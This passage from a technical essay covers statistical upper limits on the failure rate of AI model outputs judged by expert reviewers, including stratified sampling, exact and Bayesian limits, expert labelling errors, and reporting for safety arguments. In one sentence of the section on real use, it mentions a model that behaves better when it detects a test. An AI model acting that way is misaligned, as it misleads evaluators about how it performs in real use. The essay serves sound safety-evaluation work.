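Adaptive sampling has the same weakness. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pro-Active Inference* that their estimator is unbiased for any number of labels, but their intervals are guaranteed only in large samples. The estimated variance was sometimes too low, so they added a correction that widens the intervals. The correction depends on the prediction errors in the sample, so it can't account for failures outside it.

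Kim and colleagues checked their 99% intervals by drawing 100 separate sets of samples, and reported efficiency gains only for settings where coverage was within one percentage point of 99%. A team with only one set of expert labels can't check its intervals this way.

### Exact limits within each stratum

The Clopper-Pearson method avoids the false certainty by asking which failure rates could plausibly have produced the observed count. If reviewers find *k* failures among *n* outputs, the upper limit *u* solves

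Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *uⁱ* × (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* outputs from *n*, and α is the allowed chance of error, usually 5%. The left side is the chance of finding *k* failures or fewer if the true rate is *u*. With no failures, the solution is

*u* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

which is the exact form of the rule of three.

| Stratum | Failures found | 95% upper limit for the stratum | The same limit as a share of the pool |
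|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 of 124 | 13.3% | 0.13% |
| Doubtful | 0 of 183 | 1.6% | 0.15% |
| Cleared | 0 of 193 | 1.5% | 1.39% |

The doubtful and cleared strata have almost the same upper limit on their failure rates, but the cleared stratum is ten times larger, so it could contain nearly 1,400 undiscovered failures.

Exact limits are often wider than necessary. Webber calculated that two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals from samples of 20 contain the true rate 97.7% of the time on average. The extra width is reasonable in a safety argument because coverage never falls below 95%.

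*SignalCount* (2026) describes a similar approach in a service that estimates how many records match a description. When a sample contains no matches, the service reports an upper limit of 2.303/*n* or 1%, whichever is higher. The 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10, which gives a 90% limit. Users can then see "fewer than" that limit instead of zero.

### Combining the strata

The team can't add the three limits and call the total a 95% limit, because each has its own 5% chance of being too low. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* describes three valid ways to combine them.

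The simplest method, which Wright proposed in 1991, raises the confidence level of each stratum's limit before adding the limits together. With three independent strata, each limit needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/3), or 98.3%, so that all three hold at once at least 95% of the time.

Wendell and Schmee's method tests each possible total number of failures. For a given total, a program tries every way of dividing the failures among the strata and calculates the chance of an estimate as low as the observed one. If that chance is 5% or more for at least one division, the total is plausible. The upper limit is the highest plausible total. In the example, the limit is about 1,423 failures, with 41 in the flagged stratum and the rest in the cleared one.

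The third method calculates *pⱼ*, the chance of finding so few failures in stratum *j*, and combines these chances with Fisher's formula:

−2 × Σ ln *pⱼ*

It compares the result with a chi-square distribution that has twice as many degrees of freedom as there are strata. As before, a total remains plausible if at least one way of dividing it among the strata passes the test.

| Method | Upper limit for the pool | Main cost |
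|---|---|---|
| Stricter limits, added together | 2.2% | Assumes the worst in every stratum at once |
| Wendell and Schmee | 1.4% | Impractical beyond about three strata |
| Fisher's formula | 2.9% | Needs much stronger evidence from the cleared stratum |

Wendell and Schmee's method soon becomes impractical because it must search the possible ways of dividing the failures among the strata, and 300 failures can be divided among ten strata of 400 outputs in about 6 × 10¹⁶ ways. Fisher's formula needs no such search and can give lower limits when the strata are very different. It does badly in the example because the worst case puts nearly all the failures in the cleared stratum, so the other two strata add almost no evidence but still raise the threshold.

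The team can also lower the sum of separate limits from 2.2% to about 1.9% by giving most of the 5% chance of error to the cleared stratum instead of dividing it equally. The team has to choose the division before the review.

All these methods assume a fixed sample size. If the team checks the limit after every label and stops when it likes the answer, the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Spertus and colleagues' method allows such stopping. It works like a gambler making a series of bets against the claim that the failure rate is at least *u*. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and the claim is rejected at the 5% level if the total ever reaches 20. Each acceptable output can multiply the money by up to 1/(1 − *u*), so *n* reviews with no failures can give the same limit as the exact formula. But betting that much loses everything at the first failure, so a practical strategy has to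 hold some money back.

With several strata, a combined test multiplies the winnings from each stratum. Adding separate limits for three strata requires the gambler in each stratum to reach 59, but the combined test needs only a product of 20, such as about 2.7 in each. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes the combined test as potentially much more efficient when a team needs a limit only for the whole pool. A team reporting a limit for every stratum still needs separate limits.

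No method of combining the strata can remove the uncertainty about the cleared outputs. If the cleared stratum held slightly fewer than 1,386 failures, 193 reviews would miss them all more than 5% of the time. So a method that always reported a limit well below 1.4% when reviewers found no failures in the cleared sample would be wrong too often.

### Limits that depend on a prior

A Bayesian limit combines the labels with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the team believed about the failure rate beforehand. A convenient choice is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. After *k* failures in *n* reviews, the updated distribution is

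Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*)

and the upper limit is the value below which 95% of it lies. The parameters act roughly like *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary acceptable outputs. The next table applies four priors to the 193 clean reviews of cleared outputs.

| Prior | Upper limit on cleared failures, as a share of the pool |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): every rate equally likely | 1.38% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5): more weight on very low and very high rates | 0.89% |
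| Beta(1, 999): roughly 1,000 earlier clean reviews | 0.23% |
| Beta(0.001, 50): 50 imaginary reviews at the rate the grader predicts | Practically zero |

The labels are the same in every row. The prior in the last row already assumes that almost no cleared outputs fail, so the low limit mostly reflects the grader's assessment. The third prior could be reasonable if experts had reviewed about 1,000 similar outputs under the same criteria.

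Webber found that setting both of the prior's parameters to 0.5 worked best across several kinds of document search, with average coverage at or near 95%. Average coverage is a weaker guarantee than an exact limit provides. If the cleared stratum's true failure rate were just above this prior's limit, reviewers would find no failures in 193 reviews about 15% of the time, and the team would report a limit that was too low. A team that uses a Bayesian limit in a safety argument should also report the limit under at least one sceptical prior.

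### Estimating well or proving a low limit

A uniform sample of 500 with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate. The Neyman design estimates the rate more precisely, with about a third of the uniform sample's standard error, but it is worse for showing that the rate is low, because its upper limit is about 1.4% even when reviewers find no failures outside the flagged group.

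The reason is that a design can review some outputs more often only by reviewing others less often. Let *W* be the largest weight in the design, where a weight of 1 means the uniform chance of selection. Every failure then has at least 1/*W* of its uniform chance. If the failure rate is *p*, each draw finds a failure with probability at least *p*/*W*, so

chance of no failures in *n* draws ≤ (1 − *p*/*W*)ⁿ

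Setting the right side to 5% gives

upper limit after a clean sample ≈ 3*W*/*n*

A uniform sample has *W* = 1, the lowest possible value. Under the Neyman quotas, cleared outputs have a weight of 2.33, which raises the limit from 0.6% to 1.4%. The formula needs no assumptions about the grader. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) constructs limits for weighted samples that contain failures. These limits can use predictions about each item but remain valid if the predictions are useless.

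A uniform sample has the advantage even if reviewers find one or two failures in it. With two failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.25%, and 98.6% of uniform samples in the example contain two or fewer.

Neither design can support a limit of 0.1% with 500 reviews. The team would need nearly 3,000, or some other way to rule out failures in part of the pool. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines testing with mathematical proof that a program works on some of its inputs. If the unproved inputs make up a share *w* of use, the number of tests needed is multiplied by *w*. Suppose the team could prove that 60,000 cleared outputs were acceptable, perhaps because they were exact copies of an approved refusal. Then 500 clean reviews drawn uniformly from the other 40,000 would support a limit of 0.24% on the whole pool's failure rate. A high score from the grader wouldn't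 justify this step, because it isn't a proof.

### Reserving part of the budget

The team can get most of both benefits by reserving *m* reviews for a uniform sample of the whole pool and dividing the rest by the Neyman formula. If the reserved sample contains no failures, that sample alone gives an upper limit of about 3/*m* on the pool's failure rate. The team can still use all 500 labels in the ordinary stratified estimate of that rate.

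| Reserved reviews | Standard error using all labels (percentage points) | Limit if the reserved sample is clean | Chance that it is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | – | – |
| 100 | 0.050 | 2.95% | 90% |
| 200 | 0.053 | 1.49% | 82% |
| 300 | 0.059 | 0.99% | 74% |
| 400 | 0.072 | 0.75% | 67% |
| 500 | 0.137 | 0.60% | 61% |

Reserving 300 reviews raises the standard error by only about a fifth. About 270 of them go to cleared outputs, which would have received 193 reviews under the Neyman design anyway. The standard error rises steeply only when too few reviews are left for the flagged group.

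The team can lower the limit further by using all 500 labels to calculate it. With 300 reserved reviews, the whole sample contains about 52 flagged, 100 doubtful and 348 cleared outputs. If reviewers find four failures among the flagged outputs and none among the rest, Wendell and Schmee's method gives a limit of about 0.8%. The reserved sample can include flagged failures because the method allows for them.

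If the required limit is *L*, reserving about 3/*L* reviews is a simple starting point. The team should draw the reserved sample first and take the other reviews from the remaining outputs. It should also fix the quotas and the method for calculating the limit before reading any labels. Otherwise it could calculate several limits and report the lowest, which would make the stated confidence too high.

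### Expert mistakes

The limits above assume that every expert label is correct, and Kim likewise treats human ratings as the gold standard.

If experts wrongly reject only one acceptable output in 1,000, the chance of at least one false failure among 193 cleared outputs is 18%, while the chance of a real one is 0.4%. A failure reported among these outputs is therefore about 45 times as likely to be false as real. Ideally, the person giving a second opinion should not know the first verdict or the output's weight.

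The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If an expert passes a real failure among the cleared outputs, the estimate comes out 466 failures lower and nothing in the results looks unusual. When the team selects passed outputs at random for rereading, it should therefore give those with large weights a higher chance of selection.

People may miss more failures when they rarely see any. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from students who looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting increases errors when most voters are wrong. Specialists would presumably do better, but studies of radiology and airport baggage screening also find this effect of rarity. In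 the example, someone reading cleared outputs would see one failure in 45,000.

Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where members of the public label medical images. One image in five showed a cancerous cell, and labellers also got feedback on images with known answers. Labellers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed one, instead of one in five. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped.

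A review team could likewise mix known failures into each batch and leave them out of the estimate. This would also measure how many failures the experts miss. If experts never raise false alarms, the Rogan-Gladen correction divides the measured limit by the share of failures they catch. A measured limit of 0.6% becomes 1.2% if they catch half. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for language models that judge outputs, treating human labels as the truth. To correct for the experts' errors, the team needs something more reliable than their ordinary labels, such as a laboratory test or failures it planted.

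If experts catch all 30 planted failures, the exact 95% upper limit on the share they miss is 9.5%. Allowing for those misses raises the 0.6% limit to about 0.66%, with overall confidence of at least 90% because either limit could be wrong. This adjustment is valid only if the planted failures are as hard to recognise as real ones. The planted failures won't include a flaw that no specialist yet understands, and experts would miss such a flaw however many outputs they read.

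### From the pool to real use

A claim about future outputs also depends on how the pool was made. Wu and colleagues split the error in such a claim into two parts, one from reading only some of the pool and one from the pool itself being a sample. If the 100,000 outputs were a random sample of real use, the second part would have a standard error of only 0.01 percentage points, raising the total standard error from 0.049 to 0.050.

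If the pool came from a few tasks, the second error could be much larger. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested error limits that treated several runs of the same task as independent and were supposed to fail at most 5% of the time. For one judge on a collection with many similar runs per task, the limits failed 6.9% of the time when the allowed error was 10%, and 17.5% of the time when it was 20%. Two methods with a guarantee for grouped runs certified nothing on any of the 15 combinations of collection and judge. Drawing outputs from more tasks would help more than drawing more outputs from the same tasks.

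Weighting cannot correct for prompts that are missing from the pool. If the pool contains only English questions, a limit of 0.6% gives no information about failures in other languages. Kaur therefore requires that the sample be large enough, that test inputs represent real use, and that good results carry over to inputs outside the test. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could fail the last requirement even if the test prompts looked realistic.

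### What a safety argument can claim

A safety argument is a written case that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claims below are about the pool and assume the expert labels are correct.

| Sample | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 500 uniform reviews | No failures | At most 0.6% of outputs are failures |
| 500 reviews by Neyman quotas | 10 failures, all flagged | The best estimate is 0.08%, and the rate is at most 1.4% |
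| 300 reserved and 200 Neyman reviews | 4 failures, all flagged | The best estimate is 0.08%, and the rate is at most 0.8% |
| 500 reviews of flagged outputs only | 40 failures | At least 0.066% of outputs are failures |
| A deliberate search for failures | One confirmed failure | The system can fail in this way |

A random sample with no failures is strong evidence against high failure rates but weak evidence against low ones. By Kaur's calculation, 520 prompts with no failures lower the odds of a 1% failure rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but lower the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate by only about 23%.

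A search that finds no failures can be much stronger evidence, but only if it would usually find failures in an unsafe system and usually find none in a safe one. Kaur gives the example of a search that finds failures in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the search finds none, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. However, few teams know these rates for their own searches, and a search that finds failures equally often in safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence either way.

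### What to report

Readers need enough information to recalculate both the estimate and the limit. For the Neyman design, a short report could read:

Experts reviewed 124 of 1,000 flagged outputs, 183 of 9,000 doubtful outputs and 193 of 90,000 cleared outputs, drawn at random within each group. They found 10 failures among the flagged outputs and none in the other two groups. The estimated overall failure rate is 0.08%, with a 95% upper limit of 1.4% by Wendell and Schmee's method, which we chose before the review.

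The counts give every output's inclusion probability when selection is uniform within strata. In other designs, the team should publish the probability and label for each reviewed output, along with the largest weight in the whole pool. If the outputs are too sensitive to release, it can publish these numbers without the text.

The report should also describe where the pool came from, the review criteria, and who the experts were. It should state how many verdicts changed on a second reading, how many selected outputs nobody finished reviewing, and, if the team planted known failures, how many of those the experts caught.

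Publishing only the estimate would reward teams for reviewing less. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own document searches have a perverse incentive to take small samples, which are less likely to reveal documents they missed. A team that reviewed two cleared outputs instead of 193 would almost certainly report the same 0.08%, but its exact upper limit on failures in the cleared stratum would rise from 1.4% to 70% of the pool.
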